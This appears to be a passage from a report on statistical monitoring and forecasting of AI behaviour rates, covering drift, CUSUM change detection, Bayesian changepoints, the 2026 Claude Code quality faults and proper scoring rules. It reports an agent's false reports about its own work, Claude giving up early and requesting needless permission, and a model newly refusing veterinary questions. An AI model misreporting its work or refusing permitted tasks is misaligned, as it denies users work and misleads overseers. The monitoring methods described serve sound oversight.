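Behaviour is less steady in services whose provider changes the underlying system without changing the name. Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2025), in *Large-Scale, Longitudinal Study of Large Language Models During the 2024 US Election*, put over 12,000 questions to 12 models almost daily from July to November 2024. They found gradual drift, irregular day-to-day noise even at temperature 0, and sudden changes. One sudden change matched a known update to GPT-4o. Another appeared in several Claude and GPT models on September 3, with no known cause. Since those models come from two companies, something in the researchers' set-up may have changed. Across the study, the changes were mostly in wording and caution. *Changing Tunes*, which sent 200 political questions to models from three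 companies every week for 36 weeks, also found only small shifts, often at new releases, and more hedging over time.

Changes in misbehaviour can be much larger. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) compared two tests of ChatGPT-5, both run through the same API name. In mid-August, shortly after its launch, the model showed about ten times as many negative behaviours as positive ones in long conversations. By early October the ratio had roughly reversed. Different teams ran the two tests, but ChatGPT-4o's results were roughly the same both times, which suggests the tests were comparable. An average over many behaviours can also hide a change in one. Over the summer, for example, the hosted model in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* began refusing two veterinary questions that it used to answer.

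*Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms* (Vasilyev, 2026) tracked five chatbot set-ups for 30 days, from September 13 to October 12, 2026. The set-ups were Mistral's chatbot, Gemini Flash, Claude Sonnet, and Claude Opus at two effort settings. Twice a day, each scored 40 presidential actions from −5 to +5. For all but Mistral, a model's scores 25 days apart differed by 0.46 to 0.62 points on average. Two different models' scores on the same day differed by 0.67 to 0.88, except that the two Opus settings differed by only 0.38. So for most of these models, waiting nearly a month changed the scores less than switching to another chatbot would have.

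Much of even that difference probably came from the order in which the actions were listed, not from drift. The order was the same in both runs on a given day but changed overnight. This is most likely why scores from consecutive days differed by 0.08 to 0.20 points more than scores from the same day. As the gap widened from one day to 25 days, the difference grew by only another 0.06 to 0.14 points, again leaving out Mistral.

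But a rate that drifts little on average can still change sharply for a few days. Opus normally gave a score of zero to between 0.2% and 2.5% of the actions. On five days between September 15 and 21, the share was 8% at one effort setting and 14% at the other, and on September 22 it returned to normal. Vasilyev does not know the cause. Of the study's results, this is the most similar to the coding agent's false reports, because a rare response suddenly became several times more common. A persistence forecast made on September 21 would have been badly wrong the next day.

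Sonnet's answers also changed on six days, when it reported a different knowledge cutoff, and then returned to normal. Mistral's changed on September 27, when the company moved the account to a new interface, and stayed changed for the remaining 16 days of the study. Average confidence fell in a single step from 4.05 to 2.92 on a five-point scale.

Of three noticeable changes in a month, two disappeared within about a week and one lasted. Williams and colleagues likewise found considerable variation within GPT-5-series deployments. Three cases are too few to estimate φ, but they suggest that departures may not decay steadily from week to week. If two in three vanish within a week and the other lasts, the average share remaining is a third both next week and next month. The coding agent's forecast would then be about 2.5% at both horizons, compared with 3.1% and 2.4% from the damped forecast.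 The actual rate would probably be near 2% or near 3.6%, so the team would learn more from finding out whether the change will last than from refining φ.

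## Detecting a sudden change and restarting the forecast

Discounting old counts works well when a rate drifts, but poorly after a break, when the rate jumps and stays at its new level. Suppose the coding agent's rate was 2% for months and an update then raised it to 6%. With a weekly discount factor of 0.8, the average estimate would be 2.8% after one week, 3.4% after two and almost 4% after three. Each of these estimates mixes tasks from before and after the break, so none matches a rate the agent ever had. It would take ten weeks for the average estimate to come within half a point of 6%.

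A discount factor of 0.5 would cut that to three weeks, but with 200 graded tasks a week, it would also raise the typical sampling error in quiet periods from 0.33 to 0.57 points. The alternative is to keep smoothing while the rate is steady, watch for a sudden change, and restart the estimate when one appears.

### The cumulative-sum test

The statistician E. S. Page published the cumulative-sum test, or CUSUM, in 1954 as a way to inspect industrial output continuously. Hospitals now use it to monitor surgeons. It compares a normal rate $\theta_0$ with a worrying rate $\theta_1$ by giving every outcome a weight. For yes-or-no outcomes, the *Risk-adjusted observed minus expected cumulative sum (RA O-E CUSUM) chart* gives these weights:

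$$w = \ln\frac{\theta_1}{\theta_0}\ \text{for a case}, \qquad w = \ln\frac{1-\theta_1}{1-\theta_0}\ \text{for a non-case}.$$

For a rise from 2% to 6%, each false report adds ln 3, or about 1.10, and each clean task subtracts 0.042, so about 26 clean tasks cancel one false report. The recent 200 tasks, with 12 false reports, add up to 12 × 1.0986 − 188 × 0.0417 ≈ 5.35. This is the logarithm of 210, the likelihood ratio calculated earlier.

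A 5% prior probability of such a break therefore rises to about 92%, and a 1% prior rises to about 68%. Allowing for bunched failures lowers these results to about 43% and 13%.

All of this assumes that any break happened at the update. To catch a break at an unknown date, the team keeps a running score and never lets it fall below zero:

$$S_t = \max(0,\; S_{t-1} + w_t).$$

Without the reset, the score would average about −19 after 1,000 tasks at the normal 2% rate. If the rate then rose to 6%, it would take about 700 more tasks for the score to return to zero.

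The reset also changes the result for the recent logs if the false reports came late. Suppose the first 100 tasks contained two of them and the last 100 contained ten. The plain sum is still 5.35, but the last 100 tasks alone add 7.2, and the reset keeps the first 100 from cancelling any of that. The last time the score was zero is also the natural estimate of when the change happened.

### False alarms and delay

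The team raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold, and a higher threshold means fewer false alarms but slower detection of real changes. *Beyond boundaries* (2024), a review of Gary Lorden's work, describes the two measures he proposed in 1971: the average number of observations before a false alarm when nothing has changed, and the worst-case expected delay in detecting a real change. Lorden showed that CUSUM has nearly the shortest possible delay when false alarms are rare. According to *Quickest Change Detection* (2012), Moustakides later proved that it is exactly optimal by Lorden's criterion.

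*Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026) explains why no method can do much better. After a change, each observation supplies a certain average amount of evidence, called the Kullback–Leibler divergence. For the agent it is

$$D = 0.06 \ln\frac{0.06}{0.02} + 0.94 \ln\frac{0.94}{0.98} \approx 0.027.$$

To limit false alarms to one in γ observations, a detector has to collect about ln γ of evidence before it stops, so the expected delay is roughly ln γ / D, where D is the average evidence per observation after the change. With a threshold of ln 1,000, the delay for the coding agent is 6.9/0.0267, or about 260 tasks. The hallucination study looked for the point in a text where a language model starts making things up. Its signal supplied about 3.5 units of evidence per token (a word or part of a word), roughly 130 times as much as one graded task from the coding agent, so the shortest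 possible delay was a token or two.

| Threshold | Guaranteed average between false alarms | Approximate actual average | Expected delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| ln 100 | 100 tasks | 7,000 tasks | 170 tasks |
| ln 1,000 | 1,000 tasks | 75,000 tasks | 260 tasks |
| ln 10,000 | 10,000 tasks | 750,000 tasks | 340 tasks |

A longer delay is worth accepting, because each extra 86 tasks makes false alarms ten times rarer. The guarantee is very cautious here. At 1,000 graded tasks a week, the middle threshold would give a false alarm about once in 75 weeks. The 12 in 200 gave a 92% probability above, but they would not reach this threshold if they were spread evenly. The results differ because the probability used the date of the update and a prior, while the threshold has to allow for a break on any day.

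Changes in rare behaviours take far longer to detect. If both rates were a hundred times lower, at 0.02% and 0.06%, the expected delay would be about 27,000 tasks. At either pair of rates, the team needs to see about 16 false reports. Small changes also take longer to detect. A test for a rise from 2% to 4% needs about 870 tasks, and a test tuned to 6% is a poor substitute because its score falls on average whenever the true rate is below about 3.7%.

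Clustered failures also make the false-alarm figures unreliable. Seven false reports in a row add 7.7 to the running total, so one customer's broken test suite could set off the alarm in an afternoon. Counting at most one false report per session would prevent most of these alarms, provided the team measures the normal rate the same way. A stricter grader would also set off the alarm, so the team should rescore its anchor set before concluding that the agent has changed.

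Monthly reports take longer to reveal the same break. Steiner and Woodall (2016), in *Debate*, warn that pooling surgical results over time can delay noticing that a surgeon's performance has worsened. In their simulations, a CUSUM adjusted for each patient's risk detected changes better than a popular chart that also updates after every operation. A similar adjustment for the agent would set $\theta_0$ separately for short and long tasks, so that a week of long tasks doesn't look like a break.

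### The probability of a recent break

An alarm doesn't produce a forecast, and it gives no signal when a score is just under the threshold. In *Bayesian Online Changepoint Detection*, Adams and MacKay (2007) instead calculated a probability for every possible date of the last break. *Thompson Sampling in Switching Environments with Bayesian Online Change Point Detection* (2013) credits Fearnhead and Liu with working out the same approach independently.

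The method tracks the run length $r$, the time since the last break. Each possible run length has its own probability and its own counts, which include only the tasks since the break that run length implies. The hazard $H$ is the probability that a run ends at the next step. With weekly data, the update goes as follows.

1. Each run length predicts the new week's count from a prior and its own earlier counts. Call the probability that it gave to the actual count π.
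2. Multiply the probability of each run length by π. A fraction 1 − H of the result goes to a run one week longer, and the fractions H from all run lengths together go to a run length of zero.
3. Rescale the probabilities so that they add up to 1, and add the week's tasks to the counts of every run that continues.
4. Forecast the next week by averaging the forecasts of all run lengths, weighted by their probabilities:

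$$P(x_{t+1} \mid x_{1:t}) = \sum_{r_t} P(x_{t+1} \mid r_t, \text{data in that run})\; P(r_t \mid x_{1:t}).$$

The list of run lengths grows by one each week, but Adams and MacKay suggest dropping the very improbable ones, which limits the computation.

For the coding agent, take just two possibilities. Either the old run continues, with its 200 false reports in 10,000 tasks, or a new run began with the recent window. The old run gives exactly 12 false reports in 200 a probability of 0.064%. For a new run, the team could use the broad Beta(1, 19) prior, which gives that count a probability of 3.0%, or 47 times as much. If the old run continues, the estimate is 212 in 10,200, or 2.1%. If a new run has begun, the estimate is 13 in 220, or 5.9%. The forecast then depends on the hazard:

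| Hazard before the recent window | Probability of a break afterwards | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 32% | 3.3% |
| 5% | 71% | 4.8% |
| 1 in 12 | 81% | 5.2% |

With a 5% hazard, the probability of a break is 71%, compared with 92% from the CUSUM weights. The 92% is calculated for a jump to exactly 6%, a rate chosen after seeing the data, whereas the 71% is calculated over many possible new rates.

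Adams and MacKay used a constant hazard of 1/λ in their examples, where λ is the average time between breaks. *Bayesian Online Change Point Detection for Baseline Shifts* (2022) notes that a smaller λ makes the method more sensitive. A software team can improve on a constant hazard because it knows when it changed something. One of the agent's 12 earlier updates more than tripled the rate, so a hazard of 1 in 12 is reasonable for the week of an update. In an ordinary week, 1% may be more accurate. The same 12 false reports would then give a forecast of 5.2% just after an update and 3.3% in the middle of a month without updates. The hazard should stay above zero between updates because providers sometimes change hosted models without telling anyone.

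The calculation overstates the probability of a break for two reasons. First, it assumes that an agent without a break has almost exactly the archive's rate, although ordinary updates move it a little. If the no-break rate is instead drawn from Beta(6, 294), which describes the usual scatter between versions, the 1-in-12 hazard gives a 37% probability of a break and a forecast of 4.5%. Second, it treats tasks as independent. If the 200 tasks carry only as much information as 100 independent ones, the 5% hazard gives a 21% probability of a break instead of 71%, and a forecast of 2.8%. The team's estimate of how failures bunch therefore matters about as much as its choice of hazard.

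Adams and MacKay demonstrated the method on measurements from drilling a well, on share prices from 1972 to 1975, and on British coal-mining disasters from 1851 to 1962. In the well data, the estimated run length dropped to zero where the readings jumped. The mining data most resemble an agent's logs because they record rare events whose rate can change after a known reform, in this case an 1887 safety law. Adams and MacKay did not compare the accuracy of the forecasts with that of simpler methods, so the paper shows that the method gives sensible results but not that it forecasts better than discounting.

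### Switching between two forecasts

A team that already has a few candidate forecasts can use a simpler rule. In *Tracking the Best Expert*, Herbster and Warmuth (1998) studied how to combine several forecasters when different ones are best at different times. A forecaster can be a person, a model or a fixed number. Their fixed-share rule keeps a weight for each forecaster, and in its simplest version the combined forecast is the weighted average of the individual forecasts.

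After each outcome, the rule updates the weights twice. Bousquet and Warmuth (2002) point out in *Tracking a Small Set of Experts by Mixing Past Posteriors* that the first update is Bayes' rule when the loss is log loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that a forecaster gave to the outcome. The second update takes a fixed share α of every forecaster's weight and redistributes the total.

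Take one forecaster that always predicts 2% and another that always predicts 6%, with a starting weight of 5% on the latter. After 12 false reports in 200 tasks, Bayes' rule raises that weight to 92%. If α is 2% a week and the shared weight goes back in the starting proportions, the new weight is

$$0.98 \times 0.917 + 0.02 \times 0.05 \approx 0.90,$$

and the forecast is 0.90 × 6% + 0.10 × 2% = 5.6%. Herbster and Warmuth redistributed the weight equally, which gives the same forecast to one decimal place.

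The share seems to do little here, but it matters after a long quiet period. Under Bayes' rule alone, ten typical weeks at 2% would reduce the 6% forecaster's weight to less than one in a quadrillion. If the rate then jumped to 6%, that forecaster would need about seven weeks to regain its starting weight. With an equal 2% share, its weight never drops below 1%, and a single week with 12 false reports lifts it to about 68%. If the share were split in the starting proportions instead, the minimum weight would be only 0.1%, and the same week would lift it to 17%. Koolen and van Erven (2010) note in *Switching between Hidden Markov Models using Fixed Share* that equal sharing gives the best worst-case guarantee.

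That guarantee holds for any sequence of outcomes. Bousquet and Warmuth's version limits how much worse the rule can do than someone who knew in advance when to switch. For two forecasters with equal starting weights, a 2% share and one break in 52 weeks, the total extra log loss is at most

$$2\ln 2 + \ln 50 + 50 \ln\frac{1}{0.98} \approx 6.3.$$

By comparison, staying with the 2% forecast adds about 5.3 to the loss for every week that the agent runs at 6%. Fixed share therefore gives a lower total loss once a break lasts more than about a week. The guarantee is only relative to the forecasters in the set, though. If the true rate were 10%, both would be wrong, and fixed share would settle on the less wrong one.

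The 5.6% forecast is much higher than the 3.6% from credibility weighting, although both use the same logs, because the two methods make different assumptions about which rates are possible. Credibility weighting assumes that version rates cluster around 2%, so the high count is best explained by a moderately bad version and some bad luck. The two-forecaster rule allows only 2% and 6%, with a prior weight of 5% on the higher rate, so once the count made 2% implausible, the forecast moved close to 6%.

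Adding a 4% forecaster would make the set more realistic. The team could base the starting weights on the agent's 12 earlier updates, giving 9/12 to the 2% forecaster, 2/12 to the 4% one and 1/12 to the 6% one. The forecast would then be about 5.0%, or 4.3% if failures come in bunches. A forecast between 4% and 5% seems more defensible than 5.6%, because most past changes were smaller than a tripling.

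A forecaster that learns from the logs can use all the data or only the data since the latest break. Koolen and van Erven constructed sequences of ten segments in which this choice made a very large difference to the loss. They also showed how to give many kinds of forecaster a fresh start at each break with less computation than running a new copy for every possible date. A forecaster that estimates the recent rate clearly does better with a fresh start after the rate jumps from 2% to 6%.

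Bousquet and Warmuth proposed a rule for rates that return to an earlier level. It gives some of the shared weight to forecasters that did well in the past, so the combined forecast can switch back to one of them quickly even when there are many forecasters. This would suit temporary faults like the burst of zero scores from Claude Opus in September 2026, which ended after about a week.

### How people judge a break

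Many teams will judge by eye from a chart whether the rate has changed. Massey and Wu (2005), in *Detecting Regime Shifts*, ran three experiments with University of Chicago students to test how well people detect such changes. The students saw balls drawn from a mostly red urn, and at any draw the computer could switch permanently to a mostly blue one. The students knew the exact mix in each urn and the probability of a switch, so the researchers could compare their answers with those given by Bayes' rule.

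Forty students took part in the first experiment, each judging 18 sequences of ten balls. The mixes ranged from 60/40, where a single ball is weak evidence, to 90/10, where it is strong evidence. The probability of a switch ranged from 2% to 20% per draw. After each ball, the students estimated the probability that the switch had happened. In the least stable setting with the clearest signals, a blue ball should have raised the typical estimate by 23 percentage points, but it raised it by only 12. In the most stable setting with the noisiest signals, it should have raised it by 5.6 points but raised it by 2.2, so the students' reactions differed between the two settings by much less than they should have.

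A similar pattern could arise if people simply avoid reporting extreme probabilities, so the second experiment used sequences for which the correct final answer was about 40%, 50% or 60% in every setting. The 32 students still gave answers that were relatively too high in stable, noisy settings and too low in unstable, clear ones. Of 27 comparisons between settings, 23 went in the predicted direction.

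In the third experiment, 50 students predicted the colour of the next ball and earned 9 cents for each correct answer. They changed their predictions on 16.1% of draws; with the best strategy, they would have changed them on 11.3%. They should have predicted blue as soon as a switch was more likely than not. They first did so when the probability of a switch averaged 11% in the most stable and noisy setting, and 90% in the least stable setting with clear signals.

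Massey and Wu call this system neglect, meaning that people respond mainly to the signal and too little to how reliable it is or how often things change. The experiments consistently found a difference between settings, but they don't establish whether people over-react in general. Students in the first experiment under-reacted in 11 of 12 settings, while those in the third over-reacted on average.

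For most of the year, the agent's logs resemble the stable, noisy setting, because breaks are rare in ordinary weeks and one graded task gives about a third as much evidence of a change as a ball from the 60/40 urns. A team is probably most likely to raise a false alarm during these weeks. It is more likely to react too slowly just after a major update, particularly if the new failures are frequent and obvious. Writing down the hazard and the expected counts before opening the logs would help with both errors. Practice alone may not help, since the students still showed system neglect late in the first experiment, after feedback on every sequence.

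### Three faults in Claude Code

In March and April 2026, users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, complained that it had become worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced the complaints to three separate changes in the software around the models:

| Change | Started | Ended | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower default reasoning effort | March 4 | April 7 | Users found the agent less intelligent |
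| Faulty deletion of earlier reasoning | March 26 | April 10 | Forgetfulness and repetition in sessions that had been idle for over an hour |
| Instruction to write shorter messages | April 16 | April 20 | Worse coding |

The last change affected three models, and the two earlier changes affected Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. The API was unaffected. Anthropic says the changes together looked like "broad, inconsistent degradation" because they reached different users at different times. The company began investigating in early March but at first found the reports hard to distinguish from normal variation in feedback. The Decoder's *Anthropic confirms Claude Code problems and promises stricter quality controls* described the combined effect as a vague, gradual decline.

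Anthropic did not publish daily failure rates, but hypothetical ones show how sudden changes can look like gradual drift. Suppose the three faults affected 30%, 15% and 50% of tasks, with no overlap between the first two, and each raised the rate of some failure from 2% to 6% in the tasks it affected.

| Period | Overall failure rate |
|---|---|
| Before March 4 | 2.0% |
| March 4 to 25 | 3.2% |
| March 26 to April 6 | 3.8% |
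| April 7 to 9 | 2.6% |
| April 10 to 15 | 2.0% |
| April 16 to 19 | 4.0% |
| From April 20 | 2.0% |

With sampling noise added, the first five weeks would look like a slow rise. A discounted estimate would rise with it to between 3% and 4%, a rate that no group of users experienced. A single CUSUM for all tasks, tuned to a rise from 2% to 6%, would take about 2,500 tasks to detect the first fault, or two and a half weeks at 1,000 graded tasks a week.

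A separate CUSUM for the affected tasks would need only about 260 of them to detect a fault. It would find the reasoning-effort fault in about six days and the short-message fault in just under four, about when Anthropic reversed it. The deletion fault lasted 15 days, and the test would find it in about 12. Dividing the tasks into groups does not increase the total number of false alarms, because each group's score moves only when that group has a task. But dividing them in three overlapping ways, by model, session type and software version, would give about three times as many false alarms.

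This only works if the logs record what distinguishes the groups. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) reported that users' symptoms depended on when they used the product and which features they used. To isolate the deletion fault, a team would have needed to log whether each session had been idle for an hour, which few teams would think to do in advance.

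Change dates would also have helped, but only if the team raised the hazard for every change. Anthropic intended the March 26 change as an efficiency improvement, and it passed code reviews and automated tests. Weeks of internal testing showed no sign of harm from the short-message instruction. A team that raised the hazard only for changes it considered risky would probably have missed both. One evaluation in a later, broader set showed a 3% drop from the instruction, but a drop of that size is also hard to detect in logs. If it meant a fall in the success rate from 70% to 67%, a CUSUM with a threshold of ln 1,000 would need about 3,300 graded tasks to detect it.

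One customer's records did show a sharp break. According to TechRadar's *Claude cannot be trusted to perform complex engineering tasks*, Stellar Laurenzo, a director at the chipmaker AMD, counted how often an automatic check caught Claude giving up early, dodging responsibility or asking for unnecessary permission. The count rose from zero in early March to about ten a day. Any of the methods above would have detected that almost at once. Laurenzo linked the decline to a feature that hid the model's reasoning, but Anthropic does not list that feature among its three causes. A jump in the logs can show fairly well when a problem began without showing what caused it. These records also came from someone who had already noticed a problem, so they are weak evidence about other users.

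All three faults ended with a fix, which is another sudden change and takes longer to confirm from the logs than the fault itself. A CUSUM needs about 370 tasks to detect a fall from 6% to 2%, because low rates produce fewer informative cases. The forecast should also allow for a fix as soon as the team restarts it at 6%. The faults lasted 34, 15 and 4 days, or about 18 on average. If the chance of a fix is the same each day, the expected rate is about 4.7% one week ahead and 2.8% four weeks ahead. These rates are probably too optimistic for a typical fault, because Anthropic found and repaired all three of these, and an unnoticed fault can last much longer.

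## Scoring a forecast of a behaviour rate

Different methods applied to the coding agent's logs give forecasts of 2%, 3.6%, 4.5% and 6%. Each relies on assumptions about how much versions differ and how long a change lasts. If the team records its forecasts and scores them against what happens, it will eventually learn which method works best on its own agent. But some natural ways of scoring reward the wrong forecast.

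Scoring forecasts by average absolute error per task, where a task counts as 1 if it contains a false report and 0 if it doesn't, can reward a forecaster for giving a rate she doesn't believe. Suppose an engineer believes that 4% of tasks contain a false report. If she forecasts 4%, her expected error is 0.04 × 0.96 + 0.96 × 0.04 ≈ 0.077. If she forecasts zero, her expected error is only 0.04, so she gets a better score by claiming that the agent never makes false reports.

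A scoring rule is proper if forecasters can't expect a better score by reporting a forecast other than the one they believe. It is strictly proper if they would expect a worse score from any other forecast. Gneiting and Raftery's *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (2005) sets out the general theory and traces the idea back to at least 1952. It treats scores as rewards. According to *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025), most recent work treats them as losses, so lower scores are better.

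### Log loss and the Brier score

If the forecast is $p$ and the behaviour occurs in $K$ of $N$ tasks, the log loss is

$$-\left[K \ln p + (N-K)\ln(1-p)\right].$$

A forecast's log loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the outcomes, treating tasks as independent. If one forecast's loss is 1 lower than another's, it gave the outcomes about 2.7 times the probability.

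To see that log loss is strictly proper, suppose the true rate is θ. The expected loss per task is

$$-\left[\theta \ln p + (1-\theta)\ln(1-p)\right],$$

and its slope as $p$ changes is

$$\frac{p-\theta}{p(1-p)}.$$

The slope is negative when $p$ is below θ and positive when it is above, so the expected loss is lowest at $p = \theta$.

The Brier score is the average squared difference between the forecast and each task's outcome:

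$$\frac{K(1-p)^2 + (N-K)p^2}{N} = \left(p - \frac{K}{N}\right)^2 + \frac{K}{N}\left(1-\frac{K}{N}\right).$$

The Brier score is also strictly proper. Its last term is the same for every forecast, so in any one week it ranks forecasts by how many percentage points they are from the observed rate.

Suppose the team makes three forecasts on a Monday and keeps them for two weeks. It grades 200 tasks each week and finds 10 false reports in the first week and 5 in the second.

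| Forecast | Log loss, week 1 | Log loss, week 2 | Total log loss | Average Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate, 2% | 43.0 | 23.5 | 66.5 | 0.0364 |
| Combined, 3.6% | 40.2 | 23.8 | 64.0 | 0.0361 |
| Persistence, 6% | 39.9 | 26.1 | 66.0 | 0.0366 |

Persistence scores best in the first week and the base rate scores best in the second. The combined forecast has the lowest total because it is never far wrong. The second-best forecast differs between the two scores. The 2% forecast is closer to the two-week average of 3.75% in percentage points, but the 6% forecast is closer as a ratio, which matters more in log loss when rates are low.

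Two weeks are weak evidence, though. Based on the differences in total loss, the outcomes were about 12 times as probable under the 3.6% forecast as under the 2% one, and 8 times as probable as under the 6% one. If failures cluster, so that the tasks provide only half as much information, both ratios fall to about three. *Interpreting the skill score form of forecast performance metrics* makes the general point that scores are meaningful only over multiple forecasts.

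The result also depends on the forecast horizon. If the team had updated its forecasts after the first week, the persistence forecast for the second week would have been 5%, and its total would have been 64.9. The combined forecast would have risen to 4%, with a total of 64.3. Persistence fell behind mostly because the team left its forecast unchanged for two weeks.

### Forecasts of zero

A forecast of zero gets an infinite log loss if the behaviour occurs even once, because it gave that outcome zero probability. Persistence easily produces such forecasts. If the team tracks a second behaviour and finds no cases in 200 tasks, the persistence forecast is zero, and one case next week would make its total loss infinite, however well it did in every other week. The Brier score hardly penalises the same mistake. With one case in 200 tasks, a forecast of zero scores 0.005, almost the same as a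 perfect forecast of the rate.

The Jeffreys correction avoids the infinite penalty by adding half a case and half a non-case to the count:

$$\frac{K+\tfrac12}{N+1}.$$

With this correction, no cases in 200 tasks becomes a forecast of 0.25%. The log loss is 0.5 if next week has no cases and 6.5 if it has one. The correction has little effect on larger counts, moving the forecast for 12 cases in 200 tasks from 6% to 6.2%. The correction is the same as a beta-binomial update from a Beta(½, ½) prior. Laplace's older correction, (K + 1)/(N + 2), starts from a flat prior and adds twice as much to both K and N.

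Williams and colleagues applied the Jeffreys correction to the forecasts and baselines they derived from counts, but computed the log loss from the raw outcomes. That seems right, because the correction is meant to keep forecasts from being exactly 0 or 1, and outcomes don't need it.

The corrected forecast is still crude. If the true rate of the second behaviour is 0.01%, a forecast of 0.25% is 25 times too high, and the team would do better with a base rate from earlier versions. A credibility-weighted forecast doesn't need the correction, because its prior keeps it above zero.

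### Skill against two references

A loss of 64 means little by itself. A behaviour that occurs in one task in 10,000 would give a good forecaster an average loss of about 0.2 for every 200 tasks, simply because there is so little to get wrong. CAWCR, an Australian weather research centre, therefore distinguishes accuracy from skill, which is accuracy relative to a reference forecast that requires no expertise. For log loss, the skill score is

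$$1 - \frac{\text{forecast's loss}}{\text{reference's loss}}.$$

The combined forecast's skill is 3.7% against the base rate and 3.1% against persistence. These figures look small because a perfect score of 100% would require knowing in advance which tasks would contain false reports. Gneiting and Raftery give a more general formula, which divides the improvement over the reference by the improvement an ideal forecast would achieve. If the ideal forecast is based only on each week's actual rate, its total loss is 63.1, and the skill scores rise to 73% and 70%. Anyone publishing a skill score should therefore state which ideal forecast it uses.

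The team needs both references because a forecast can easily beat persistence after a temporary burst of failures, or the base rate after a lasting change in the rate. *Prediction Beyond the Medium Range with an Atmosphere-Ocean Model* (2024) counts a weather forecast as useful only if its error is smaller than those of both persistence and the long-run average.

Murphy argued that the reference should be the best linear combination of persistence and the long-run average, even though this would lower the skill scores of many operational forecasts. Weather forecasters generally agree that the reference should be the most accurate naive method, and the combination is more accurate than either component alone. He noted that this result had been known for about thirty years but had little effect on practice.

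The coding agent example shows why the choice matters. The 3.6% forecast is a linear combination of the two simple forecasts, with 40% of the weight on persistence. Suppose a more elaborate method that allows for a sudden break had forecast 4.5% for both weeks. Its total loss would have been 64.2, which is lower than the loss of either simple forecast but higher than that of their combination. A team that compared the method only with the 2% and 6% forecasts would have credited it with added skill, even though a weighted average of those forecasts does better.

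The team has to set the combination's weights from earlier data, since weights chosen in hindsight would make the reference unfairly hard to beat. *Making reference solar forecasts with climatology, persistence, and their optimal convex combination* (2019) finds that the right reference depends mainly on the autocorrelation at the forecast horizon, which is $\phi^h$ in the damped forecast. Knaff and Landsea also included the recent trend in their ocean temperature forecasts, described in *An El Niño–Southern Oscillation Climatology and Persistence (CLIPER) Forecasting Scheme* (1997). They deliberately left out physical reasoning so that the scheme could serve as a "no-skill" baseline for more sophisticated models.

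Each behaviour also needs its own base rate. Hamill and Juras (2006) examined how common weather scores can misestimate skill when forecasters pool places with different climates. Suppose one behaviour always occurs in 1% of tasks and another in 9%. Someone who forecasts those two rates every week shows no ability to predict changes, but gets a Brier skill score of about 3% against a pooled base rate of 5%.

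### Why a skill score makes a poor incentive

Gneiting and Raftery point out that skill scores are generally improper even when the underlying score is proper. Suppose the team averages its weekly skill scores, using the 2% base rate as the reference. The reference's loss is small in weeks with few false reports, so dividing by it gives those weeks more influence on the average. A forecaster who believes the rate is 4% would therefore get the best expected score by reporting about 3.5%. This incentive to misreport shrinks if the team adds up the losses over many weeks before dividing.

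*Evaluating probability forecasts* (2012) describes a proper alternative by Robert Winkler, which replaces the average reference score in the denominator with a separate weight for each forecast. It is simpler to subtract the reference's loss than to divide by it, and the difference is still proper because the forecaster can't influence the reference's loss. It seems sensible to reward and test forecasters on this difference, and to use the percentage only to describe the result.

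### Errors as factors

For rare behaviours, people often want to know whether a forecast was wrong by a factor of two or a factor of ten. Williams and colleagues measured this with the symmetric multiplicative error,

$$\max\left(\frac{\text{forecast}}{\text{outcome}},\ \frac{\text{outcome}}{\text{forecast}}\right).$$

For the coding agent, this error is about 1.4 in both weeks with the combined forecast. With the base rate it is 2.5 in the first week and 1.25 in the second, and with persistence it is 1.2 and then 2.4.

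This measure reveals errors that are hard to see in log loss. For GPT-5.4, Williams and colleagues forecast 1.3 cases of extremist content per 100,000 turns and found 4.6, which is off by a factor of 3.5. They forecast 127 cases of fabricated facts and found 322, which is off by a factor of 2.5. The fabricated-facts error is the smaller factor, but it adds about 40 times as much log loss per turn because the behaviour is much more common. A serious underestimate of extremist content would therefore barely change the average log loss over categories.

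However, the factor is unreliable when there are few cases. Suppose the forecast rate is correct and produces two cases on average in the graded sample. Even with the Jeffreys correction applied to the outcome, chance alone would make the forecast look wrong by a factor of two or more about 28% of the time. With 200 expected cases, that would almost never happen. The factor gives a twofold error the same weight in both cases, while log loss accounts for the amount of evidence behind it.

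The corrected factor isn't a proper score either. Someone who expected 0.1 cases in the sample would get the best expected score by forecasting 0.5, because the corrected outcome is never lower than that. Williams and colleagues therefore used factors to describe their results and log loss to test them, which seems sensible.

### Calibration and sharpness

A single rate doesn't show how uncertain the forecaster is. Treating 3.6% as the exact rate in a week of 1,000 tasks implies a 95% interval of about 25 to 48 false reports. The beta-binomial forecast, which allows for uncertainty about the rate, gives 18 to 58. To find out which interval is more realistic, the team has to score the whole predictive distribution, meaning the probability the forecast assigns to each possible count.

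In *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness*, Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery (2007) recommend making forecasts as sharp as possible while keeping them calibrated. Forecasts are calibrated if outcomes occur as often as the forecasts imply, so that about 95% of outcomes fall inside the 95% intervals. They are sharp if their distributions are narrow.

To check calibration, the team can record each outcome's percentile in its forecast distribution. For a week of 200 tasks, a count of 10 is at about the 82nd percentile of the beta-binomial forecast and a count of 5 is at about the 26th. Over many weeks, the percentiles should spread evenly from 0 to 100. Clustering at both ends suggests the forecasts are too narrow, and clustering in the middle suggests they are too wide. Detecting miscalibration can take more than 20 weeks. Over 20 weeks, a calibrated 95% interval should miss about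 once, but an interval that covers only 80% of outcomes has a 7% chance of missing no more than once.

Outcomes can be spread evenly across a forecaster's percentiles even when the forecasts are poor. Gneiting and colleagues simulated 10,000 outcomes, each with an average that changed from one occasion to the next. The ideal forecaster knew the current average, another always issued the same long-run distribution, and a third made biased forecasts whose errors balanced out. All three had nearly flat percentile charts. Log loss separates the first two, with the long-run forecaster's loss higher by about 0.35 per outcome on average. Someone who forecast the same wide range for the coding agent every week could be perfectly calibrated but no help in planning how many reviewers are needed.

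A proper score rewards both calibration and sharpness. One such score is the log loss, which for a full distribution is the negative logarithm of the probability assigned to the observed count. If a week of 1,000 tasks has 36 false reports, the beta-binomial forecast has a log loss about 0.6 higher than the forecast that treats 3.6% as exact, because it spreads its probability more widely. If the week has 60 false reports, the beta-binomial's loss is about 4 lower, because it assigned that count a probability of about 1 in 300, compared with about 1 in 20,000 for the exact-rate forecast.

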